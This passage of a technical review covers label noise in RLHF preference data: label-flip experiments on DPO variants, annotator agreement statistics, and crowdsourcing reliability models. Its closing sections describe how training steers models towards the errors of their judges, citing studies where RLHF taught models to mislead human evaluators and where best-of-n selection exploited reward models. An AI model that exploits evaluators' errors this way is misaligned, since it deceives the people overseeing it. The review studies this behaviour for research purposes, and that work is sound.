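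The noise seems to have caused the decline by leaving the model less to learn from, not by making it memorize bad labels. When every label was random, the model's accuracy on its training labels barely improved over five passes through the data.

*How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2026) analyzes theoretically how performance on new data falls as the noise rate rises, for DPO and several related losses. The speed of the decline depends on the type of noise, the distribution of the preference data and the number of samples. The guarantees cover models trained for a limited number of steps, which is closer to practice than the usual assumption that training reaches the minimum of the loss. According to Afsharrad and colleagues, the analysis implies that moderate noise need not prevent learning if the data are well structured.

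Some experiments found a gentle decline in performance, but Xu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Gao, Alon and Metzler in which a 10% increase in the flip rate could lower a language model's win rate by 30%.

### Errors about the strength of a preference

Afsharrad and colleagues also tested a milder error, moving labels up or down by one level with equal probability. Even when they shifted every label, the model scored 0.846 on RewardBench, about the same as with the original labels. They credit the learned thresholds with absorbing systematic bias, but random shifts in both directions create little bias. A one-level shift also never reverses a preference, since at worst it turns "slightly better" into a tie.

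Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, concentrated errors on hard judgments. Their version of DPO uses labels that state which of two comparisons shows the stronger preference. Training then pushes the reward gap in the stronger comparison above the gap in the weaker one. They derived the labels from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which language models had scored each response, and kept each label with probability

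σ(d/τ),

where d is the difference in strength between the two preferences and τ is a temperature. Errors are most common when the two preferences are about equally strong, and a higher temperature makes all errors more common.

The table shows the flip rates for two values of d and the results for Llama-3.2-3B. Accuracy is the share of test comparisons that the model ranks correctly, and the win rate is against ordinary DPO. Balanced sampling uses each comparison equally often as the stronger one, while random sampling uses strong preferences more often in that role.

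| Temperature | Flip rate at d = 1 | Flip rate at d = 4 | Accuracy, balanced | Accuracy, random | Win rate, balanced | Win rate, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 2% | 80.6% | 67.2% | 56% | 56% |
| 4 | 44% | 27% | 83.4% | 69.3% | 56% | 56% |
| 16 | 48% | 44% | 84.3% | 69.5% | 56% | 59% |

Chittepu and colleagues conclude that their method is robust to this noise. But at a temperature of 16, the labels contain little information even when d is 4, and no score is lower than at a temperature of 1, so the scores in this test seem to depend little on the labels. With random sampling, some of the damage may already be present at the lowest temperature, since the same method reached 71.1% accuracy and a 62.4% win rate without added noise.

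When Chittepu and colleagues flipped labels uniformly instead, win rates fell as the flip rate rose from 10% to 50%. The balanced version's accuracy rose slightly even at 50%, where the labels are random. The researchers suggest that its high accuracy may come mainly from how it samples comparisons rather than from the labels.

A wrong label in this experiment only swaps the comparison that the model trains on with the one that sets the required gap. It doesn't reverse either of the original preferences, so the experiment, like the one-level shifts, tests errors about how strong a preference is, not about its direction.

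Flipped labels on close pairs need not prevent a reward model from learning the correct ranking. If annotators choose the better of two responses with probability σ(g/τ), where g is the reward gap and τ is the temperature, their labels follow a Bradley–Terry model with every reward divided by τ. Ordinary training on enough labels then recovers the correct ranking at any temperature, although the learned gaps are also divided by τ.

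### Flips tied to content

Xu and colleagues used a harsher rule to test FA-DPO, their method that estimates a separate flip rate for each comparison. They started from UltraFeedback and HH_Golden, a version of Anthropic's dialogues in which the chosen and rejected responses come from clearly different sources. They removed UltraFeedback comparisons whose scores differed by 0.5 or less, which left 42,400 of the 61,100 training examples. This filter removes close calls but would keep any pair that the scoring models ranked wrongly by more than 0.5.

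Xu and colleagues used a logistic regression to score each comparison on features such as the length of the responses. They adjusted the regression so that the desired share of comparisons scored above 0.8, then reversed the labels of those comparisons. Each comparison's flip rate is therefore either 0 or 1. The Massart and Tsybakov noise models exclude such systematic errors, whatever the average flip rate.

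If a model learns the pattern completely, it prefers the worse response in every comparison of the affected kind. With a share η of such comparisons, an accuracy of A without flips becomes

η + (1 − 2η)A.

The table compares this prediction with the accuracy of Pythia-1B, a one-billion-parameter language model, on test data without added flips. The value of A in the prediction comes from ordinary DPO.

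| Dataset | Flips | Predicted if the model learns every error | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH_Golden | 0% | – | 98.9% | 99.2% | 96.8% | 99.6% |
| HH_Golden | 10% | 89.1% | 93.5% | 93.2% | 96.7% | 99.2% |
| HH_Golden | 20% | 79.3% | 83.5% | 82.5% | 87.8% | 98.1% |
| HH_Golden | 30% | 69.6% | 73.3% | 73.3% | 73.7% | 99.0% |
| HH_Golden | 40% | 59.8% | 58.6% | 60.9% | 56.8% | 98.8% |
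| UltraFeedback | 0% | – | 68.2% | 67.2% | 70.1% | 73.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 10% | 64.6% | 61.8% | 62.6% | 65.9% | 67.2% |
| UltraFeedback | 20% | 60.9% | 58.6% | 59.0% | 61.7% | 69.8% |
| UltraFeedback | 30% | 57.3% | 55.4% | 56.7% | 56.9% | 71.0% |
| UltraFeedback | 40% | 53.6% | 51.9% | 53.9% | 47.7% | 70.8% |

Ordinary DPO stays within five percentage points of the prediction in every row, so the small model seems to have learned most of the added errors as if they were preferences.

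The two corrections for uniform noise give little protection. cDPO does about as well as ordinary DPO. rDPO beats DPO by three to four points at 10% flips, but it loses most of that lead at 30% and does worse than no correction at 40%. The formula for a mismatched flip rate explains why. If rDPO assumes a rate of 40%, the effective rate is 300% on the reversed comparisons and −200% on the others. Both are outside the possible range for a flip rate, and the loss pushes the model further towards the given label in both groups, including the group where every label is wrong.

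Accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons is a poor guide to how much wrong labels damage a model's own writing. Xu and colleagues had another language model, DeepSeek-V3, compare responses from the trained model with responses from the model before preference training. On HH_Golden, DPO won 87% of these comparisons without flips and only 34% with 10% flips, although its accuracy fell by just five points. rDPO still won 83% with 10% flips, but between 54% and 58% at higher flip rates. On UltraFeedback with 40% flips, DPO won 64%, although its accuracy was close to chance.

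FA-DPO's accuracy hardly falls as more labels are flipped, and on UltraFeedback it is higher with 40% flipped than with 10%. But the test favors FA-DPO, because a logistic regression created the errors and FA-DPO uses another to look for them. To make the task less artificial, Xu and colleagues limited FA-DPO to features based on length, which were enough to tell most flipped comparisons from the rest. The experiment doesn't cover errors that depend on which response is longer (FA-DPO's features can't express this) or on something outside the features, such as a false claim that sounds plausible.

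FA-DPO also depends on its warm-up phase. With 20% of the labels in HH_Golden flipped, it reached 96.8% to 98.6% accuracy with a warm-up, depending on how often training switched between the two models. Without a warm-up, it reached 77.0% to 85.0%, about the same as ordinary DPO. This agrees with the earlier analysis, in which the result depended on what the language model had learned by the end of the warm-up.

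### Equal numbers of random and patterned flips

None of these studies compares equal numbers of random and content-tied flips on the same data, but the table puts their results on a common scale by showing how much of a model's accuracy above 50% remains after the flips. For random replacement, a tie counts as half an error, so replacing 50% of the labels amounts to a flip rate of 25%. The random-replacement models were trained with the method of Afsharrad and colleagues, and the others with ordinary DPO.

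| Flips | Model and test | Flip rate | Above-chance accuracy remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Llama-3.1-8B, RewardBench | 12.5% | 89% |
| Random | Llama-3.1-8B, RewardBench | 25% | 75% |
| Random | Llama-3.1-8B, RewardBench | 37.5% | 65% |
| Tied to content | Llama-3.1-8B, UltraFeedback | 20% | 83% |
| Tied to content | Llama-3.1-8B, UltraFeedback | 40% | 52% |
| Tied to content | Pythia-1B, UltraFeedback | 20% | 47% |
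| Tied to content | Pythia-1B, UltraFeedback | 40% | 10% |
| Tied to content | Pythia-1B, HH_Golden | 20% | 69% |
| Tied to content | Pythia-1B, HH_Golden | 40% | 18% |

The figures for Llama-3.1-8B with content-tied flips assume an accuracy of 79% without flips, which is about what FA-DPO reached.

When about 40% of labels were flipped, flips that depended on content did more damage than random ones in every case. At about 20%, they did more damage only to the smaller model. The larger model, Llama-3.1-8B, kept at least as much of its accuracy as it did under random flips, though the comparison is rough because the benchmarks differed. It may have learned less of the pattern in the flips because Xu and colleagues trained for only one pass through the data and adjusted only a small set of added weights.

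These experiments therefore do not show that a modest number of patterned flips is always worse than the same number of random ones. In theory, the difference should grow with the size of the dataset, because more labels reduce only the damage from random flips. Testing this would require training on datasets of several sizes with each kind of flip.

The corrections for uniform noise do no better on the larger model. At 40% content-tied flips, Llama-3.1-8B reached 65.0% accuracy with ordinary DPO, 65.7% with cDPO, 64.0% with rDPO and 78.9% with FA-DPO. Results for Mistral-7B were similar, at 62.1%, 63.2%, 63.1% and 78.5% in the same order.

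### Leaving out labels or adding trustworthy ones

Pan and colleagues' method, SelectiveRM, ignores labels that do not fit those of similar responses, and does not estimate flip rates. It applies to ratings of single responses rather than comparisons, and uses *optimal transport*, a mathematical theory of the most efficient way to turn one distribution into another.

SelectiveRM first converts each prompt and response into a vector z, using a language model whose weights stay fixed. It then calculates the cost of matching the label r of item i with the reward model's prediction r̂ for item j:

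cost(i, j) = ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖² + ℓ(rᵢ, r̂ⱼ).

Here ℓ is an ordinary loss, such as squared error. A match has a low penalty if the two responses have similar content and the prediction is close to the label. A transport plan assigns labels to predictions with the lowest total penalty, and training adjusts the reward model to reduce that total further.

If the plan has to use every label, wrong labels still influence the reward model. SelectiveRM therefore requires the plan to match only a share κ of the total, so it can leave out the labels that fit the predictions worst. If each label could match only the prediction for its own item, SelectiveRM would keep the share κ of labels with the lowest loss, much like the trimmed maximum likelihood method of Mandal and colleagues. But it also allows matches between similar items, so the predictions for an item's neighbors can count in favor of keeping its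 label.

In an artificial example, the plan left out all the wrong labels once κ fell to 0.6, which was the share of clean labels. Pan and colleagues report that SelectiveRM also outperformed existing methods on several benchmarks. But setting κ too high forces the plan to use wrong labels, and setting it too low discards correct ones.

Pan and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the reward model's error against the true ratings, equal to the transport cost plus a term for the remaining noise. For partial matching, the bound covers only the items the plan keeps, so it can be low even if the reward model is wrong about everything else. The proof also assumes that the loss satisfies the triangle inequality, which means that the loss between two values is never greater than the sum of their losses to a third value. Squared error violates this, because the loss between 0 and 2 is 4, while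 the losses from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 add up to 2.

Checking whether similar items have consistent labels helps catch isolated slips, but not mistakes shared across those items. Suppose ten similar responses all deserve a rating of 1, and annotators rate eight of them 0. A reward model that predicts 0 for all ten matches the eight wrong labels with almost no loss. With κ = 0.8, the plan can then leave out the two correct labels, and all the remaining labels match the model's predictions.

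Trustworthy labels like those that *CleanRM* uses can reveal mistakes that annotators share, but only if there are enough of these labels. If annotators make the same mistake on 10% of items and a developer obtains trustworthy labels for 100 random items, about ten of these labels will contradict the annotators. That is enough to reveal a problem, though perhaps not enough to identify what the affected items have in common. If the mistake affects only 1% of items, the sample has a 37% chance of containing none of them. A developer who suspects a particular bias, such as a preference for length, can find it with fewer trustworthy labels by choosing items where the shorter response might be better.

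## Measurements of real annotators

Label-flipping experiments don't show which errors people actually make. Chew and colleagues distinguish three sources of error. Suppose two people judge the same claims on two occasions, so that each claim gets four labels. A lapse of attention affects one label, a gap in one person's knowledge affects both of that person's labels, and a misleading claim can affect all four. Each way of measuring error detects some of these errors and misses others.

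| Method | Momentary lapses | One person's lasting habits | Mistakes most annotators share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the same person twice | detects | misses | misses |
| Comparing annotators with each other | detects | detects | misses |
| Comparing annotators with experts | detects | detects | detects if the experts don't share them |
| Comparing annotators with checkable answers | detects | detects | detects if the answer key is right |
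| Looking for labels that a trained model contradicts | detects many | detects some | misses those the model has learned |

### From agreement to error

Two people who err independently at the same rate e agree when both are right or both are wrong:

A = (1 − e)² + e² = 1 − 2e(1 − e), so e = (1 − √(2A − 1))/2.

The InstructGPT contractors agreed 73% of the time, so the equation gives an error rate of about 16%. It also has a second solution, about 84%, because two annotators with that error rate would also agree 73% of the time.

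If the flip rate varies between items, 73% agreement is consistent with a range of average error rates. Two annotators disagree on an item with probability 2η(x)(1 − η(x)), which is at least η(x) when η(x) is 1/2 or less. Without systematic errors, the average error rate is therefore at most the disagreement rate, 27%. It is at least 16%, the value when all items have the same flip rate. If systematic errors are possible, the upper limit rises to 84%.

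Bucarelli, Purificato and colleagues, in *When Annotators Disagree*, extend the calculation to more than two categories. They assume that all annotators have the same symmetric error probabilities, that their errors are independent given the true label, and that the frequency of each category is known. They also assume that annotators are right more than half the time in every category, which excludes solutions like the 84% error rate.

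Published agreement rates for preference labels are mostly between 70% and 80%. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues found 77.3% agreement among labelers who had not taken the screening test. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), labelers who compared summaries agreed 72% of the time. *TaP* (2025) reports nearly 80% agreement among people who judged 300 samples.

| Annotators | Agreement | Error if all flip rates are equal | Highest average error without systematic errors |
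|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, training labelers | 72.6% | 16% | 27% |
| InstructGPT, second group | 77.3% | 13% | 23% |
| Summaries, labelers | 72% | 17% | 28% |
| TaP, human annotators | about 80% | 11% | 20% |

Annotators who share a misconception can agree often and still be wrong often. If 95% of annotators choose the same wrong response, two of them agree 90.5% of the time. In the earlier dataset of 1,000 comparisons, annotators would agree on 80.6% of labels. That implies an error rate of 11% if all flip rates are equal, but the actual rate is 19.5%.

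### Corrections for chance and filtered agreement

Many papers report Cohen's kappa instead of raw agreement:

κ = (A − A₀)/(1 − A₀),

where A₀ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each annotator uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In *PairPref* (2026), two annotators agreed on 99.5% of 200 checks of paired test situations, yet kappa was 0. This happens if one annotator approves all 200 and the other approves 199, since chance agreement is then also 99.5%. Such data contain almost no information about whether the annotators could recognize a bad case.

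Filtering can raise either measure. *HelpSteer2* (2024), a dataset of helpfulness ratings, collected up to five annotations per sample, kept the three that agreed most and added further quality checks. These steps excluded about half of the annotations and raised kappa for helpfulness from 0.465 to 0.706. Some of that increase would have occurred even if the discarded ratings were as accurate as the rest. Any five yes-or-no votes include at least three that match, so keeping the three most similar would produce perfect agreement even if annotators voted at random. The effect is weaker on a five-point scale. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a dataset of direct comparisons, also keeps only the three most similar annotations.

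### Asking the same person twice

Repeated questions measure how stable a person's answers are. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of responses to their own ChatGPT queries, where only one response in each pair was written with access to personal information about them. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the pairs again and preferred the same response 68% of the time. If every judgment had the same independent chance of a lapse, that chance would be 20%. The true rate of reversals may be lower, because switching to "about the same" also counted as a change.

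Participants repeated 74% of the choices they had first called "much better" and 59% of those they had called "slightly better". The Bradley–Terry model predicts a difference in this direction, but the two groups had only 46 and 29 pairs, so the observed difference could easily be due to chance.

The researchers also trained a model that predicted 72.8% of the strong preferences. Such a model could score above the 74% repeat rate, because a repeat can fail through a lapse on either occasion, while a prediction is tested against only one answer. If the lapse rate is 15%, as 74% implies, a model that always predicted a participant's usual choice would be right about 85% of the time.

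*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines two existing datasets for contradictions. In PRISM, where people rate chatbot responses, the researchers found 44 cases in which a person rated identical exchanges at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 25 of the cases as non-attitudes (answers from people with no real opinion) and 14 as preferences that people construct on the spot from whatever seems relevant.

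These 44 cases can't provide an error rate, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. The researchers also give conflicting estimates of how common such inconsistencies are. The main table for PRISM lists 136 inconsistent ratings among 683 pairs of similar exchanges, or 20%. In a robustness check with the same similarity threshold, the count is 24,138 among 43,933, or 55%.

In the second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 annotators rated how harmful prompts were. Ghafouri and colleagues identified three pairs of prompts that made the same request in different words. In 17% of cases, an annotator's ratings of the two versions differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, so some of the differences may reflect distinctions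 that the annotators considered real.

The researchers then calculated an inconsistency ratio for each annotator, which compares how much the annotator's ratings vary within a theme, such as self-harm, with how much they vary across random sets of prompts. Leaving out annotators with high ratios changed the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts. In an appendix's simulation with panels of five randomly drawn annotators, the majority changed on 17 prompts when only the more consistent half voted and on 11 when only the less consistent half did.

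The more consistent half also gave harm ratings that were 13.2 points higher on average than those of the less consistent half. Removing the less consistent half therefore raises the overall average by about 6.6 points, half the difference, although the abstract gives the full 13.2 points as the effect of filtering. Still, because the less consistent annotators gave lower harm ratings, their errors are unlikely to cancel out.

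But the ratio does not measure whether people would repeat their answers. If someone rates harmless questions about self-harm low and dangerous ones high, their ratings vary widely within the theme, even if they would give the same ratings a week later. The changed majorities show that harm labels depend on who votes, but not which labels are right. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

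### Experts and checkable answers

Experts make mistakes too. In one check for the summarization study, labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time (±4 points). Agreement of 73% would result if each researcher erred independently 16% of the time, and even a labeler who never erred would then agree with a researcher only 84% of the time.

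Agreement within and between the groups can reveal mistakes that only one group shares. If labelers and researchers err independently around the same target, their agreement rates should satisfy

(2A_LR − 1)² = (2A_LL − 1)(2A_RR − 1),

where L stands for labelers and R for researchers. If labelers shared a misconception that researchers lacked, they would agree with each other more than this formula predicts. In the study's final evaluations, labelers agreed with each other 73% of the time and with researchers 73% of the time. Together with the researchers' own 73%, these figures show no sign of such a misconception. A mistake common to both groups would not affect the test.

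The earlier *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reported lower agreement. The researchers chose the same response as each other out of four about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 25%, and they agreed with the hired labelers less than half the time. The labelers may have been careless, or they may have shared an understanding of the task that differed from the researchers'.

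Checkable answers give a better standard for measuring label errors. PRM800K contains human judgments of individual steps in solutions to mathematics problems. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of automatic grading, cites an estimate that about 20% of these labels are wrong. Errors can therefore be common even when correctness is objective, but the estimate doesn't measure whether other annotators would make the same ones. Automated checkers also make errors. In one audit of 226,000 responses that checkers had rejected, 38.5% were correct, and the usual cause of the error was a difference in language, formatting or notation.

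Comparing the error rate on checked answers with the rate at which annotators disagree gives a simple test for systematic error. If annotators are wrong more often than they disagree, the majority must be wrong on some items. For example, if 20% of labels are wrong and annotators disagree 10% of the time, some items must have flip rates above 1/2. A negative result doesn't rule out systematic error, because reliable labels on easy items can hide it. The test barely detects the error in the dataset of 1,000 comparisons, where 19.5% of labels are wrong and annotators disagree 19.45% of the time, although annotators are usually wrong on a tenth of the items.

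None of these studies reports both several votes per comparison and a verified answer, so they don't show how often the majority is wrong. The evidence on particular biases is also indirect. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) cites two earlier studies in which style and sycophancy substantially influenced human and AI judgments, but its own annotators rarely mentioned such influences in the written explanations of their choices. Stylistic factors appeared in 5.9% and sycophantic ones in 1.4%, compared with 90.1% for factors close to the dataset's main criteria, such as helpfulness and correctness.

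The developers think this shows that their instructions kept annotators focused on substance. But an annotator who trusts a response because it sounds confident would probably still say they chose it for its accuracy. A better test would use pairs in which one answer is known to be wrong, and separately vary the wrong answer's length, confidence and agreement with the user.

### Inferring reliability from patterns of agreement

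The Dawid–Skene model estimates each annotator's reliability without an answer key. According to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019), Dawid and Skene designed it to infer patients' true responses from several recorded answers. Each annotator m has a confusion matrix, which contains the probability h_m(k, c) of giving label k when the true label is c. Given the true label, annotators answer independently:

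P(k₁, …, k_M | c) = h₁(k₁, c) × … × h_M(k_M, c).

Developers can fit the model with expectation–maximization, as in LCPO.

A simplified version with two equally common categories and one error rate per annotator shows where the information comes from. Suppose three annotators have error rates of 10%, 20% and 30%. The first and second agree on 74% of items, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%. The values of 2A − 1 are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, and each is the product of the two annotators' values of 1 − 2e. For the first annotator,

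(1 − 2e₁)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64,

so e₁ is 10%, provided that annotators are right more often than wrong. Two annotators would provide only one equation for two unknown rates.

*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) explains that in the full model, an annotator's response depends on the item only through its true label. The noise is therefore class-conditional, with separate rates for each annotator. *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) also describes the simpler one-coin version used in the example, which assumes uniform noise for each annotator.

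Items that are hard for everyone violate the independence assumption, even if annotators never communicate. Suppose nine annotators share a misconception about 10% of items and are right about everything else, while a tenth is always right. The nine always agree, so the model treats their answers as the truth. It assigns them an error rate of zero and the tenth an error rate of 10%. If a developer then gives more weight to annotators with low estimated error rates, the correct answers lose influence.

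Models of label noise can also do poorly when workers' expertise varies by type of item. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) considers two groups of workers, each expert on one type of item and ignorant of the other. In this case, the error of majority voting falls exponentially, but the error of the Dawid–Skene method can fall only at a polynomial rate. Dawid–Skene uses a single set of reliability estimates for each worker, so it can't represent someone who is excellent on medical questions and guesses on legal ones.

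### Labels that a model contradicts

Pan and colleagues estimated the noise in five datasets with Cleanlab, an open-source tool that flags a label when a trained model strongly predicts a different one.

| Dataset | Source of labels | Labels examined | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | people and AI | 118,251 | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | people | 28,264 | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 97,816 | 6.1% |
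| HH-RLHF | people | 321,600 | 39.0% |
| SHP | people | 355,456 | 47.8% |

The 39% figure for HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dialogue dataset, is unlikely to be its flip rate. If annotators independently mislabeled 39% of every kind of comparison, two of them would agree only 52% of the time, far less often than annotators did in the preference datasets above.

Much of the 39% may come from treating each response as a separate item. HH-RLHF records which of two responses someone chose, so a good response still gets the label "rejected" if the other was better. Suppose that the quality of the two responses is independent and annotators never make mistakes. A response better than 80% of all responses then loses 20% of its comparisons. Even a model that scored each response's quality perfectly would contradict a quarter of these correct labels if it had to predict them from one response at a time. Cleanlab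 would flag only the stronger contradictions, but those would still include correct labels.

The estimates can also be too low, since a model can learn the annotators' shared mistakes. On the 1,000 comparisons, a model that always predicted the majority answer would contradict 135 labels. Of those, 115 would be real errors and 20 would be correct labels on misleading pairs. The other 80 errors, all on misleading pairs, would match the model's predictions. Pan and colleagues did not report having people check the flagged labels. Checking only the flagged labels would miss those 80 errors, so reviewers would also need to check a random sample of the unflagged ones.

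### How errors vary and coincide

The evidence against a single flip rate is fairly strong. In the summarization study, agreement between researchers ranged from about 65% on the hardest comparisons to 80% on the easiest. If flip rates are constant within each group, these figures correspond to flip rates of 23% and 11%. Agreement reached about 95% when the researchers discussed the comparisons, but discussion can also lead people to agree on a wrong answer.

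Majority votes in that study help to show how flip rates vary between comparisons. On the comparisons with enough shared labels, individual labelers agreed with researchers 72% of the time, and the majority of three labelers did so 77% of the time. If all flip rates were equal and errors independent, the majority should agree with a researcher about 78% of the time. If every disagreement came from pairs on which people choose at random, the majority would do no better than one labeler, at 72%. Moderate differences between comparisons therefore fit the result better than a sharp division into obvious pairs and pairs labeled at random, at least for these summaries.

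Stated strength of preference was a weaker guide to difficulty in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), which tested whether some annotators' judgments in HelpSteer3 predicted another annotator's choice. Agreement was only 3.65 percentage points higher when the evidence for a preference was strong than when it was weak. The filter that keeps the three most similar judgments may have hidden part of the difference. Testing the combined label against the votes that produced it gave 100% agreement at every strength, so the researchers based their conclusion on separate votes.

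Annotators' errors can coincide when they have been given the same information, as well as when they see the same difficult item. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, recruited 259 people to compare videos of a simulated self-driving car. Before starting, one group saw the car drive well, another saw it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. Each person then compared 15 pairs of legal drives, with one drive in each pair faster and the other more cautious. After attention checks and balancing, 46 people remained in each group.

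The people who had seen the crash chose the cautious drives more often than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small. If we draw one person at random from each group, the one who saw the crash has the more cautious average about 66% of the time, counting ties as half. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video, and the analysis used only answers given with extreme confidence. Still, the experiment shows how one piece of background information can shift a group's choices in the same direction.

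Many datasets can't be used to test whether annotators' errors are independent. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) needed at least two independent judgments of every response and notes that in some open datasets with many annotators, each person rates a different subset. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) says that annotator identifiers are not reliably available. Without them, a researcher can't tell whether ten similar errors came from ten people or one.

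### Disagreement that is not error

People can also disagree because they want different things. *Diverging Preferences* found that annotators made opposing choices on 39% of pairs in MultiPref, which has four annotators per pair, and on 24% in HelpSteer2, which has three to five. These figures exclude pairs on which everyone reported a tie or only a slight preference. The researchers read samples of the disputed pairs and identified likely causes, often more than one per pair.

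| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

The last row covers mistakes by the language model, which some annotators may overlook and others may consider minor. Annotator error is most likely in this row. In the other rows, both choices can be correct for the people who made them. A preference for longer responses is an error if the extra length makes a wrong answer look right, but not if the reader wants more detail.

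Annotators also sometimes disagree because they interpret the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator and emotionally supportive to another. Each may answer consistently, so asking them twice would not reveal the difference. Clearer instructions could remove this kind of disagreement, but not disagreement caused by different values.

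Reward models trained in the standard way often fail to reflect disagreement among annotators. In *Diverging Preferences*, a reward model trained on combined HelpSteer2 ratings scored two responses an average of 1.57 points apart when annotators agreed on the better one, and still 1.34 points apart when some annotators strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) derives what DPO learns when groups have different rewards. With unlimited data, its learned reward ranks responses by *Borda count*, the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the response to a randomly chosen alternative from the dataset. This ranking can differ from the ranking by average reward.

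| Summary | Group A's reward | Group B's reward | Group C's reward | Average reward | Average vote share against the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 | 49.8% |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50.3% |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 | 49.8% |

DPO ranks the medium summary first, although it has the lowest average reward and no group strongly wants it. This happens because votes compress large differences in reward. Group B's reward is 3 higher for a short summary than for a medium one, but that difference can raise the short summary's share of the group's votes only from 50% to 95%.

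The ranking also depends on the mix of alternatives in the dataset. In another of their examples, two groups disagree about which of three responses is best. Increasing the third response's share of the data from 2% to 4% changes which of the other two responses DPO ranks first, even with unlimited labels and no change in anyone's preferences.

Anonymous votes aren't enough to determine which response has the higher average reward. Suppose 60% of votes favor response A over B. Everyone might value A more by 0.41, so A has the higher average. But the votes would split the same way if 68% of people valued A more by 2 and the other 32% valued B more by 6, and then B would have the higher average. Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can learn the ranking by average reward from such data without information about the annotators.

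Even just knowing that the same person made two of the choices helps, because the two choices together contain information about how much rewards differ between people. Shirali and colleagues use this information to correct DPO approximately. If every group judges every pair of responses, minimizing a certain loss leads to the best policy for the average reward, but this loss uses only the pairs on which all groups agree. They prove that no loss of this kind can use the disputed pairs and still lead to that policy, so a developer who wants to learn from those pairs has to train separate reward models for the groups.

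## When training steers towards the judge's errors

The noise models and measurements so far treat the items being judged as fixed. But a language model in training writes its own responses, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring ones more common. If a judge overrates some kind of bad response, training leads the model to produce more responses of that kind.

Suppose a judge is always wrong on 1% of ordinary items and right on the rest. If training makes those items 50 times as common, they become half of the output, and the judge's error rate rises from 1% to 50% although the judge has not changed. If the average flip rate on ordinary items is a, and training makes no item more than k times as common, the new average can be as high as k · a. Massart noise limits this increase because the flip rate of every item is at most η. With η = 0.4, the error rate stays at or below 40% whatever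 the model writes.

The bound also affects which way training pushes. Ideally, training multiplies each response's probability by a factor proportional to e^(r/β). Suppose 1% of responses contain a flaw, and judges choose a flawed response over a sound one 61% of the time. A reward model fitted to these votes scores the flawed responses 0.45 higher. With β = 0.1, training raises their share from 1% to about 47%. If judges chose the flawed response 49% of the time instead, the same training would lower that share to 0.7%. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) suggests that raters' slight preference for antithesis, a figure of speech, could similarly become a strong habit in the model.

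Under Massart noise, training can still reward misleading answers. Suppose a judge approves or rejects single answers, with a flip rate of at most 40% on each. The judge then approves correct answers at least 60% of the time and wrong ones at most 40%, so a model that can answer correctly raises its approval rate by doing so. But if the model can't answer correctly, it can still raise its approval rate by replacing wrong answers that the judge nearly always rejects with wrong answers that the judge approves 40% of the time.

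Developers can steer towards errors without further training by generating n responses and keeping the one with the highest score. If 1% of responses exploit an error in the reward model, a batch of 16 has a 15% chance of containing at least one, and a batch of 69 has a 50% chance. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested this kind of selection with reward models trained on corrupted labels. When half of the labels were corrupted, the selected responses were no better than random ones, yet the reward model's scores kept rising. Ordinary accuracy on pairs was also a poor warning sign, because it barely changed even when a sixth to a third of the labels were corrupted, which was enough to halve the reward signal.

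### Judges before and after training

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how often people misjudged a model's answers before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In one task, the model answered questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens by choosing one of two answers and arguing for it. In the other, it wrote short programs. Both tasks had a standard of correctness independent of the judges in the experiment. Several people without a time limit had settled the answers to the questions, and each program had to pass a set of tests, 34 on average.

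The researchers hired 35 people to judge the answers and 10 students to judge the programs. Judges had three minutes and access to the passage for each answer, and ten minutes for each program. The researchers paid more for correct judgments and did not tell the judges which model had produced an output. For the questions, they trained with two reward models, one fitted to judgments of similar arguments and one fitted to general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had shown that the judges relied on a few simple tests.

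| Task and reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

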